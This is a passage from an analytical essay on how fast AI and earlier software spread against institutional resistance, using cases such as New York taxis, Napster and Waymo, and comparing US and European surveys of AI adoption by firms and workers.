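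Lee (2023), in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, assessed the essay differently, by listing the most successful internet start-ups founded since 2009. Many of them, such as Instagram and Zoom, had entered fields that technology companies already dominated. Payment companies like Stripe offered a better interface to ordinary banking. Start-ups that moved into physical industries mostly struggled, and even Airbnb had only a modest share of lodging. Lee concludes that Silicon Valley tends to underestimate the complexity of the physical world.

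Lee's test is whether start-ups replaced the old institutions, as Andreessen predicted. This test misses changes inside those institutions. People still go to the same hospitals, but the staff now keep most of their records on computers. Software can therefore spread widely even if start-ups don't replace the old institutions.

### New York's taxi medallions

Lee considers ride-hailing a marginal improvement on taxis, but the economist Samuel Hammond thinks it overthrew a system of regulation. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond argues that institutions depend on the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking what they do. Cities licensed taxis when these costs were high. Smartphones then matched riders with drivers directly, and ratings partly replaced licensing. Resistance was often violent, but the benefits forced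 cities to give way. Hammond expects AI to cut the same costs in many more fields, so he forecasts that in the early 2030s medicine and law will defend their legal privileges "in vain" and eventually adopt AI even though it undercuts their old businesses.

New York is Hammond's main example, and the losses there were large. A medallion is a permit that lets a yellow cab pick up passengers who hail it on the street, and the city has issued fewer than 14,000. The City of New York's *June 2014 Medallion Sales Chart* (2014) lists sales of ordinary individual medallions at $970,000 to $1.05 million. Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*, using city data, reports that the average price peaked at $1.32 million in 2014 and was $79,106 in May 2021, a fall of 94 percent. Prices have recovered only a little. AutoMarketplace's *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices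 Climb 24%* (2025) gives $115,000 for October 2025, and the taxi commissioner mentioned a range of $90,000 to $200,000 in a hearing transcribed by citymeetings.nyc (2025).

Uber caused only part of the fall in medallion prices. A 2019 *New York Times* investigation found that reckless lending had pushed prices far above what a cab could earn, so some of the fall was a credit bubble bursting. Uber also had an easier legal path into New York than Hammond's account suggests. Only medallion cabs could take street hails, but anyone could order a car in advance from a licensed company, and the city didn't limit the number of those cars. An app let riders order a car just minutes ahead, so Uber could compete with medallion cabs without overturning the medallion system.

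Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to about 10 percent in five years. New York's trip records suggest a slower, though still large, decline. Yellow cabs made roughly a quarter of all yellow-cab and app trips in February 2019, and didn't fall to a tenth until January 2021, when the pandemic had emptied Manhattan's offices.

The other part of Hammond's claim, that private platforms replaced the public commission as the market's regulators, is mostly wrong about New York today. In 2015 the mayor proposed to cap the number of app cars. Uber added a mock option to its app to show riders how long they would wait under the cap, and the city backed down. But in 2018 the city passed a law that allowed a cap. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) keeps a pause on new licences, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible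 cars. There were 103,618 licensed cars, down from 120,126 in August 2019. The commission also sets drivers' minimum pay by the minute and the mile. When the companies began locking drivers out of their apps to avoid paying it, the commission adopted rules against the lockouts. In 2026 it required the companies to send a quarter of all trips to electric or wheelchair-accessible cars.

App trips still grew by 4.9 percent over the year, to 22.1 million in December 2025. The taxi trade therefore failed to keep the apps out, and the later rules reshaped the service. The remaining yellow cabs now depend for some of their work on Uber, which forwarded more than 800,000 Manhattan ride requests to taxis in one recent month. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* that the average yellow-cab driver takes home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax.

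Control became concentrated in far fewer hands as use spread. Thousands of people and small companies had owned medallions, whereas the commission licenses only two high-volume app companies, Uber and Lyft. This made the commission's work easier, because it could demand trip and pay data from two companies instead of inspecting thousands of cabs. An earlier essay in the same *AI and Leviathan* series cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that railways and telegraphs helped the American government grow in the nineteenth century by making it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. Hammond expects AI to weaken governments overall, because he thinks it will spread faster in private companies than in government, but software that records every transaction can also strengthen a regulator.

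Another weakness of the analogy with medicine and law is that ratings are a poor substitute for a medical licence. Riders know within minutes whether a trip went well, so their ratings are informative. But a patient may not learn for years that a doctor missed a tumour, and a client may never learn that a contract was badly drafted. AI could replace the licence only if someone could check its work in a way that patients and courts trusted.

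### Recorded music after Napster

Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers for free, and the record companies sued. A federal appeals court ruled against Napster in February 2001, and the service closed that July. Its users moved to Kazaa, LimeWire and other services that were harder to shut down. According to the Recording Industry Association of America, US recorded music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to less than $7 billion in 2014.

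Listeners wanted to get single songs immediately, but record companies took years to sell them that way. Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003, and Spotify reached the United States in 2011, twelve years after Napster. By 2024 revenue had risen to $17.7 billion, 84 percent of it from streaming, but after adjusting for inflation revenue was still about a third lower than in 1999.

The lawsuits didn't save the CD, but they shaped what replaced it by establishing that a legal service needed the record companies' permission. The companies used this requirement to obtain shares in Spotify and most of its income. About two thirds of Spotify's income goes to owners of recordings and songs. Andreessen was right that software companies would deliver the music, but the three largest record companies still control most of the recordings people want to hear.

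They followed a similar course with AI, but faster. In June 2024 the three companies sued Suno and Udio, whose AI generates songs from written descriptions. By the end of 2025 Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both, in deals that included plans for licensed services.

### Uber in Denmark and Airbnb in New York

Uber began operating in Copenhagen in 2014 with drivers who had no taxi licence. Danish courts treated this as illegal taxi driving and fined drivers, some heavily. A new taxi law in 2017 required meters, cameras and seat sensors. Uber left that April, when by its own count it had about 2,000 drivers and 300,000 users in the country. It returned in early 2025 through a partnership with Drivr, a Danish taxi company, and its app there now books ordinary licensed taxis.

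Denmark kept out unlicensed drivers, but Danes continued to order taxis by phone app from the taxi companies themselves. The 2017 law also phased out the old limits on the number of taxis, so the incumbents lost some of their protection. People who believe that good software always spreads can therefore cite Denmark, as can people who believe that professions can defend themselves.

Short-term rentals in New York are a better test of enforcement, because the restriction stayed much the same while the results changed greatly. In 2010 New York State banned renting out a whole apartment in most residential buildings for less than 30 days. Airbnb hosts ignored the ban, since inspectors would have had to find them one apartment at a time. In September 2023 the city began enforcing Local Law 18, which requires hosts to register and prohibits platforms from processing payments for unregistered stays.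 Hosts must also be present and can take at most two guests.

Inside Airbnb, a project that collects listings and campaigns against the company's effects on housing, counted 22,434 short-term Airbnb listings in the city that August and 3,227 at the start of October, a fall of 86 percent. The total number of flats on the site fell much less, because many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more, which the law doesn't cover. Attempts to restrict short-term rentals had failed for 13 years, but this one worked within a month, even though Airbnb was just as useful to travellers as before, because the city had moved the check from the individual flat to the company that took the payment.

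### Hospital records and the 2009 subsidies

Few people openly opposed electronic health records, but American hospitals barely used them until the government paid them to. In the American Hospital Association's surveys, 9.4 percent of hospitals had at least a basic system in 2008. The 2009 HITECH Act offered hospitals and doctors payments for using approved systems and threatened later cuts for those who didn't. The payments eventually came to more than $30 billion. By 2015, 83.8 percent of hospitals had at least a basic system. If adoption followed a logistic curve, that pace would take it from 10 to 90 percent in about eight years, compared with 31 years for cloud computing in European firms.

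Some hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, could not claim the money, so their adoption rates suggest what might have happened without it. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) found that adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. Annual growth therefore sped up by about eight points more among eligible hospitals. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is good evidence that the payments caused most of the acceleration.

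The main obstacle was that hospitals paid for the systems while others received much of the benefit. If a shared record prevents a duplicate scan, the insurer saves money and the hospital loses a fee. Competition can't easily overcome that kind of delay, because a hospital that buys the software may gain no advantage over its rivals. At 3.2 percentage points a year, adoption would have taken about 23 years to reach the level it reached in seven.

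The subsidies spread the software widely but left control of it with a few companies. By 2024, Epic, the company behind the sepsis tool, supplied about 42 percent of American acute-care hospitals and Oracle about 23 percent, according to the research firm KLAS. Those two shares alone contribute nearly 2,300 points to the concentration index.

### Writers, therapists and taxi drivers against AI

The American film and television writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days and produced one of the first union agreements on generative AI. The agreement lets studios use AI, with limits that mostly protect writers' pay and credit. Studios can't treat AI output as a writer's source material, which would reduce both, and they can't make writers use AI. They must tell writers if they give them AI-written text. Writers can use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

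Such an agreement binds only the studios that sign it, and writers have to bargain for the same terms again when it expires. It does not cover someone who makes an AI-written series for YouTube. If audiences moved to such work, writers could lose their jobs even while the agreement remained fully in force, much as the established law firms could lose clients to new firms without changing their policies.

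Illinois went further than the studios' agreement in August 2025, when it banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists can still use it for scheduling, notes and similar support. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed restrictions earlier that summer, and Utah had regulated mental health chatbots instead of banning them. In September, the Associated Press reported that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans.

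The Illinois law has therefore held against companies that sell AI as therapy. It does little about a person who tells a general chatbot about a panic attack, because the supplier never offered therapy and the user never asked for a licensed provider. Employers who banned chatbots at work had a similar problem, because employees could still use them on their own phones. The law could move people from specialised products, whose makers have some reason to plan for a crisis, to general ones, whose makers have less. Finding out whether it has done so would require data on how people in Illinois use chatbots compared with people in similar states.

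Driverless taxis are the hardest case for the claim that software disruption cannot be resisted, because they work and New York has still kept them out. In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) reported in June that Waymo, a sister company of Google, was operating in ten other US cities but that the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions had blocked it in New York. In *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, Sayers (2026) expected no service there for some time.

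In July a team at Hunter College reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire cars. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws (Nessen 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 87 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's data came from other cities, so the results may not carry over exactly to Manhattan traffic. But they are more convincing than if Waymo had produced them, because the team's leader, Sam Schwartz, is a prominent sceptic of self-driving cars.

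Money hasn't been decisive either so far. In *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, Jefferson (2026) found that the two companies spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State in six months and still didn't get everything they asked for, even though the governor supported both of their priorities. That total overstates spending on the fight over driverless cars, because $12.7 million of it went through an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to car insurance.

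Self-driving cars were weak evidence of slow adoption when most of the delay came from developing them. In New York, the delay now comes from politics and law. Similar worries about jobs and safety did not stop the cars in the ten other cities, so it is reasonable to argue that New York's ban will eventually end. But the ban has remained in place even after the arrival of self-driving cars that appear much safer than the human-driven cars it protects.

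### The fall in software shares in February 2026

Early in 2026, investors decided that the software industry might be the next to be disrupted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Marc Andreessen made a dire software prediction 15 years ago*, reports that software companies' shares lost more than $1 trillion in a sell-off that traders nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (software rented by subscription). Morgan Stanley analysts said investors feared that companies that needed fewer employees would need fewer subscriptions, since suppliers usually charge per user. Investors also feared that companies might write their own software with AI, or that AI agents might work across many programs so that nobody opened the programs any more.

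Share prices can fall because investors' expectations change, even before any customer leaves. A simple way to value a company that will grow forever is to divide its yearly profit by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the growth they expect. If r is 10 percent and g is 5 percent, the company is worth 20 times its profit. If investors lower g to 2.5 percent, it is worth 13.3 times its profit, a third less. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the amount investors would pay per dollar of software revenue fell by about the same proportion, 33 percent.

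Sinofsky's reply, *Death of Software. Nah*, published during the sell-off, argued that demand for software is nowhere near satisfied and that AI would change who builds software but not reduce how much people need. He accepted that some companies would fail, but he expected a complete change in companies and their products to take longer than a career, and not to happen broadly "on any investing timeline". He works with Andreessen's firm, which has invested heavily in business software, so he was hardly neutral.

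So far the results support him. Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reports that the main index of American software shares fell more than 26 percent from late January to April, then rose by October to its highest level since November 2025. Expected profit growth for the year had risen from 13.8 to 20.6 percent. One strategist warned that the real test could come in late 2027, when new data centres make AI coding cheaper. But share prices reflect investors' forecasts, so the recovery is no better evidence of what customers did than the fall was.

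Revenue is better evidence. Salesforce, whose customer-records software many investors saw as especially exposed, reported on 2 December that its quarterly revenue had grown 13 percent to $11.63 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). But $470 million of that came from Informatica, a company Salesforce had bought, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew only 8 or 9 percent. Salesforce forecast growth of 8 to 10 percent for the next quarter, less than analysts had hoped, and its shares fell more than 10 percent that evening.

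These figures show slower growth than the headline suggests, and no mass departure of customers. They may also lag behind customers' intentions. Salesforce's chief executive said the company had lengthened its contracts of every type, and a customer with a three-year contract can't leave until it ends. The company is also buying potential rivals. It completed the $3.6 billion purchase of an AI customer-service company during the quarter and agreed to buy another for $2.7 billion.

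Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, argues that investors were too early and misjudged which products would be replaced first. One person can decide to replace a personal productivity tool at little cost. Selland expects systems that hold a company's records to be safer for now but to be displaced one task at a time. This forecast matches the history of bottom-up adoption and can be tested. If Selland is right, individual subscriptions should shrink years before companies replace Salesforce.

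Customers may also keep Salesforce but stop opening it directly. In December the company launched a plugin that lets salespeople use their Salesforce records through ChatGPT, after similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. The software would then remain in use, but the AI supplier would control the interface employees see.

### Why the famous cases are mostly victories

Napster, Uber and Netflix are famous because they disrupted an industry. People rarely hear about start-ups that spent their money on lawyers to deal with a licensing board and then closed. Suppose companies make 100 attempts to enter protected industries and 20 succeed. If 90 percent of the successes become famous but only 5 percent of the failures do, the public hears of 18 successes and 4 failures. The success rate would then seem to be about 80 percent, when it is actually 20 percent.

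DoNotPay, an American company that advertised a "robot lawyer", planned in early 2023 to have its AI tell a defendant, through an earpiece, what to say in traffic court. It dropped the plan after its founder said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later made it pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. France and Germany, like Denmark, defended their taxi licences. Uber also gave up its service with unlicensed drivers in those two countries in 2015, and now works there with licensed ones.

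DoNotPay probably lost because its product wasn't good enough, as defenders of the thesis could argue. But if they explain every loss this way, the claim that much better software always wins can't be tested. Testing it requires measuring the software's advantage before the outcome is known. Crash figures provide that measurement for driverless taxis, which makes New York's decision a better test of the thesis than most.

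Time creates a bias in the opposite direction. A defeat for the opponents is usually final, since nobody is going to restore the $1 million taxi medallion, but some of the defences that have held so far may turn out to be delays. A verdict on New York's taxi rules in 2010, or on its short-term rental law in 2020, would now be wrong. A simple count of cases would therefore be misleading even if the sample were fair.

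### What separates the outcomes

The cases are too few and too hand-picked to give a success rate. Comparing them is more useful, particularly where the same product was subject to different rules.

| Case | Could customers start without approval? | What opponents could act on | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York taxis against Uber | Yes | Licences for cars, from 2018 | Failed, then reshaped |
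| Recorded music | Yes | The right to license songs | Reshaped |
| Uber in Denmark | Yes | Drivers without licences | Held |
| Short-term rentals in New York | Yes | Payments, from 2023 | Failed, then held |
| Hospital records | No | Nothing, as cost was the obstacle | Delayed |
| Hollywood writers | No | The studios' need for writers | Reshaped |
| AI therapy in Illinois | Yes, with a general chatbot | Products sold as therapy | Held in part |
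| Driverless taxis in New York | No | Permits for cars | Held |

Direct access to customers helps software a great deal, but it didn't save Uber in Denmark or most of Airbnb's short-term listings in New York. Both services also needed something the authorities could find, such as a driver, a flat or a payment. Napster's successors needed only a copy of a song on somebody's computer, and the record companies never managed to suppress them all. A rule is therefore much easier to enforce when a service has a physical presence or a licence that someone can lose.

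Customers who already use a service can also defend it. When the mayor threatened Uber in 2015, it had many thousands of New York riders to mobilise. Waymo has none in the city because it has never offered a regular taxi service there, while its opponents know what they could lose. Suppose driverless taxis would save each of 8 million residents $20 a year and cost each of 100,000 drivers $1,600. The total gain and loss would both be $160 million, but each driver would have 80 times as much money at stake as each resident, and so more reason to attend a hearing. A company has a large advantage if it can win users before opponents organise, but it can't do this if its product needs a permit first.

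Adoption also depends on who pays and who benefits. A listener who copied a song got all of the benefit at once, while much of the benefit of a hospital's record system went to others. In health care, an insurer or the government pays most bills, so a patient who prefers an AI's advice can't make the insurer pay for it. Opponents can therefore slow AI in medicine without banning it, by refusing to reimburse it.

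If these patterns carry over, it will be hard to stop people from using AI for information, such as an explanation of a lease or a second opinion on a rash. Licensed professions should find it easier to keep control of acts that require a signature, like prescribing a drug or filing a case in court. They would lose some routine work but keep their formal powers. This is less disruption than Hammond predicts, though a profession could still lose much of its income.

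The number of AI suppliers affects how well these defences work. New York could control short-term rentals once it made a few platforms responsible, and it can set drivers' pay because two companies handle nearly all the app trips. A state that wanted chatbots to stop giving legal advice could put similar pressure on three or four AI companies. If people could run an equally good open-weight model on their own computers, the state would have to take legal action against users, as the record companies did after Napster closed.

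## What surveys of firms and workers find

Statistical agencies, central banks and academics have surveyed firms and workers about AI use. Their estimates for the United States at the end of 2025 range from 18 to 78 percent. The surveys differ in what they count as use, whom they ask, and whether they give large firms more weight than small ones. Almost all the questions are about whether people use AI, not whose AI they use, so the answers provide little evidence about who controls it.

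### The Census Bureau's business survey

The largest source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million American employers into six panels and questions each panel every 12 weeks, so it can publish new results every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent that month to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent.

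The new wording raised measured AI use by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen 2026). The increase was larger in manufacturing presumably because factories use AI more in the office than on the production line.

Use has grown steadily since. It rose from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the two-weekly figures that the consultancy Kent Applied tabulates in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then had to change the question again, because an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The first two results under the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

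The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to the October 22 release for each size of firm:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

These figures don't support Andreessen's claim that small businesses are ahead of large ones, although the smallest firms are slightly ahead of those with 5 to 19 employees. But the question favours large firms. If every employee had a 5 percent chance of using AI, 19 percent of four-person firms would have at least one user, and so would almost every firm with 250 people. Allen also points out that a large firm is more likely to answer yes even if AI matters less to its business.

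Short-term movements in the series have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use at large companies falling from around 14 percent to 12 percent. Under the broader question, the share of those companies using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to over 40 percent in October.

Over longer periods, growth has roughly followed a logistic curve. The ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't grew by about 70 percent a year under the old question and about 66 percent a year under the new one. At the second rate, half of American firms would use AI around the end of 2028 and 90 percent by 2033. The rise from 10 to 90 percent would take just under nine years, which is within the five to ten years Amodei suggested in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades could still be right, because it is for the full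 effects of AI, and a firm can answer yes after using AI to write one advertisement. Growth could also slow, as it did for online shopping.

Two heavily regulated industries use AI at above-average rates. In May, 33.9 percent of firms in finance and insurance used AI, against 19.8 percent of all firms and about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care and social assistance has stayed slightly above the national rate. These figures show that heavily regulated industries can start using AI fairly quickly, but they aren't a fair test of whether rules slow adoption, because banks and clinics also do far more paperwork than shops.

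### How firms use it, and what happened to jobs

From November 2025 to February 2026 the Bureau added detailed questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent. Using these responses, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, and that these firms had 32 percent of the jobs. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52 percent, and production and distribution were among the least common.

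Tabarrok reports from the same questions that 64 percent of adopters changed nothing about their business to use AI. Another 15 percent trained existing staff, 15 percent built new workflows, and just over 1 percent hired someone with AI skills. Most of these firms are more like the factory owners who installed electric motors without changing the building. The productivity J-curve therefore can't explain weak results at those firms, because they haven't made the investment that would cause a dip.

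Few firms said AI had changed how many people they employed. In early 2024, 2.8 percent said it had increased their total employment over the previous six months and 2.6 percent said it had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, although more than three times as many firms were using AI, by the measure used in each year. Among firms using AI, 44 percent said it supplemented work that an employee already did, and 10 percent said it performed a task that an employee used to do.

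Within that last group, the share who said AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years, and the share who said a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that firms which had put AI into more functions, or had invested more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. Once the analysis controlled for these two factors, use by individual workers had no significant link to job cuts. These are correlations, and a firm already cutting staff might turn to AI to cope. But they suggest that the effects so far are small partly because use is shallow, which makes them a poor guide to the effects of deeper use.

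### What executives report and expect

Brookings' figure of about 70 percent of firms comes from a different kind of survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted with central banks, of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, most commonly to generate text with a language model. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. These were chief executives and finance directors, so their own use may not reflect that of their staff.

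More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not changed sales per employee. On average, they expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25 percent. Employees in the United States, who were asked the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

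A gain of 1.4 percent over three years is less than half a percent a year. An executive who expects so small a gain has little reason to fear that a rival with AI will take all the firm's customers, so most of these firms evidently don't believe the overwhelming-force thesis about their own industries. But the average would also be 1.4 percent if one firm in ten gained 14 percent and the others gained nothing, and those few firms might then take business from the rest. The executives also answered before most 2026 models existed.

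Firms' short-term forecasts of their own AI use have become quite accurate. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison of forecast and actual use. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were. In 2023, firms had expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. The recent accuracy is some reason to trust firms' six-month forecasts of AI use, but hardly any reason to trust their forecasts of productivity in 2028.

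### Why the figures differ so much

The American estimates from the end of 2025 count quite different things:

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same | The same | Jobs at those firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
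| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Jobs at firms that use language models | 54% |
| The same | The same | Jobs at firms that use any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason the survey results differ is that the surveys use different samples and count different things. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they have only 27 percent of the jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and have 56 percent of the jobs.

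Three different figures can each be correctly reported as an economy's AI adoption rate: the share of firms that use AI, the share of jobs at those firms, and the share of workers who use it themselves. Suppose an economy has 900 firms with 10 employees each and 100 firms with 500 employees each. If 16 percent of the small firms and 35 percent of the large ones use AI, that is 144 small firms and 35 large ones, or 18 percent of all firms. The 144 small firms employ 1,440 people and the 35 large ones employ 17,500, out of 59,000 jobs in total, so 32 percent of jobs are at firms that use AI. If half the employees at those firms use it themselves, 16 percent of workers do.

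Weighting explains only part of the gap. When the Census Bureau's economists counted jobs instead of firms, their figure rose from 18 to 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to the executives' 78 percent. Most of the remaining gap must come from differences in who answers and what they count as use. A manager who once asked a chatbot to improve a letter might tell a central bank that the firm uses AI, but tell the Census Bureau that no business function used it in the past two weeks. Around 10 percent of the Census Bureau's respondents said they didn't know. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure.

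A European survey gives an idea of how much of the gap is very light use. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports on a December 2025 survey of about 5,000 firms by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The survey gives more weight to sectors and size classes with more economic activity. About 70 percent of firms reported using AI, nearly the same as in the four-country survey. But only 7 percent of firms called their use significant, while 31 percent called it moderate and 33 percent called it very infrequent or experimental. Without that last group, the total falls to 38 percent, which is not far from the Census Bureau's 32.

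The high estimates are therefore best read as the share of jobs at firms where someone has tried AI, and the low ones as the share of firms that use it routinely. Neither estimate is close to the share of firms that depend on AI.

### Official figures for Europe

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share of EU businesses with at least ten workers that used AI in 2025 at 20 percent. The Brussels Times article *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share was 7.7 percent in 2021 and 13.5 percent in 2024, and that it ranges from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark.

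Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* reports that 37 percent of German enterprises with ten or more workers used AI in 2026. The share was 33 percent among small enterprises, 49 percent among medium-sized ones and 73 percent among large ones. The German and American surveys differ too much to conclude that large German firms are far ahead of large American ones, at 41 percent. The European questionnaire lists technologies, which reminds people of ones they had forgotten, and it doesn't limit them to the past two weeks.

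Small European firms seem to be adopting AI along the same curve as large ones, three or four years behind. Between 2023 and 2025, use rose from about 30 to 55 percent at large firms and from about 6 to 17 percent at small ones. AI World, an online publication, points out that the gap between them grew from 24 to 38 percentage points. But when one group follows the same logistic curve later than another, the gap always widens at first and closes later. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters grew by similar amounts, about 2.8-fold at large firms and threefold at small ones, which fits this pattern. This is mildly reassuring about the fear that only the largest firms will benefit, though a lead of three or four years could still be enough to win customers permanently.

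The central bank's survey also found that larger firms were more likely to use AI, but they were no more likely to use it heavily. About 87 percent of large euro-area firms reported at least some use, compared with 60 percent of those with fewer than ten employees. Only 7 to 8 percent of firms in every size class reported significant use. Firms founded around or after the release of ChatGPT were more likely to be heavy users than firms five to ten years old, which fits the argument that new firms don't have old procedures to change.

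The same survey included an experiment on competition. Firms guessed what share of similar firms in their country had invested in AI, and about 80 percent of them guessed too low, by 18 points on average. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true share. Those firms planned to put nearly 2 percentage points more of their investment into AI over the next year; the average plan was 9 percent. Fear of rivals therefore appears to overcome inertia, as Amodei argues, at least in firms' plans. It has done so slowly, partly because firms don't know what their rivals are doing.

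### Workers and households

Worker surveys show more use than the Census Bureau's business survey. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Use was highest in finance and professional services, at over 60 percent, but grew fastest in manufacturing. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) reports newer Census Bureau data in which about 55 percent of workers use AI on the job. About a third of those users said it saved them one to two hours on their assignments.

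Frequent use is much rarer. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, and Gallup found 8 percent using AI daily in mid-2025. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, 35 percent of executives reported up to one hour of AI use a week, and 29 percent reported between one and five hours.

Some workers use AI at firms that do not officially use it. In answer to the Census Bureau's detailed questions, 23 percent of firms said their workers used AI for tasks, while 18 percent said the firm used it in a business function. The difference is small, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found some firms where only workers used AI for tasks and others where the firm used it in a function but no workers used it for tasks. AI is evidently spreading both through workers' own use and through adoption by firms, as earlier business software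 did.

Household use of AI varies widely with income and education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) summarises a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, in which 57 percent of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The share was 40 percent in households earning under $25,000 and 77 percent in those earning $150,000 or more. It was 30 percent among people who hadn't finished high school and 75 percent among those with a bachelor's degree. Men reported more use than women, at 62 percent compared with 52 percent. People over 55 reported the least use of any age group, at 45 percent.

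Office work is a more likely reason for the income gap than price, because 67 percent of employed people reported household use, against 44 percent of the unemployed. Price can't explain much of the gap, since anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. Richer households also tend to have more members, and one user is enough for the whole household to count. The results are old for this subject, and a repeat of the survey would show whether the poorer groups are catching up, as the small European firms appear to be, or have stopped.

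### Why some firms don't use AI

The reasons non-users give could help decide between the theories. If Patel is right that AI can't yet do most of the work, firms should say they have no use for it. If the problem is obstacles to adoption, firms should mention rules, skills, old systems or risk. The Bureau's draft form for its first detailed AI survey, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, had separate boxes for technology that is not applicable to the business and for laws that prevent or restrict its use.

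In the latest survey round, 63 percent of North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to their operations, Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. About 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge, and about 22 percent cited privacy or security. Only 7 percent cited cost, and 6 percent cited a lack of skilled workers. Firms could choose more than one reason. Smith says the state's results closely track the national ones.

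"Not applicable" is weak evidence about what AI can do, and so weak support for Patel, because the people who give this answer mostly don't use the technology. The answer can also mean several things. Census Bureau researchers gave barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners as examples of businesses that might not yet see a use for AI (Fortune, 2024). A chatbot can't cut hair, but it might save a barber an hour a week by taking bookings. Other firms may think AI doesn't apply to them because nobody there has tried a recent model.

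European firms give different reasons, mainly because the surveys asked different kinds of firms. The central bank asked light and moderate users as well as non-users for their two main reasons. A lack of AI skills was the most common, at 25 percent of answers, followed by privacy and ethical concerns and by incompatible systems, at 19 percent each. Lack of usefulness accounted for 16 percent, distrust of AI's results for 13 percent, and costs that exceeded the benefits for 9 percent. At large firms, lack of usefulness accounted for only 8 percent and incompatible systems for 23 percent.

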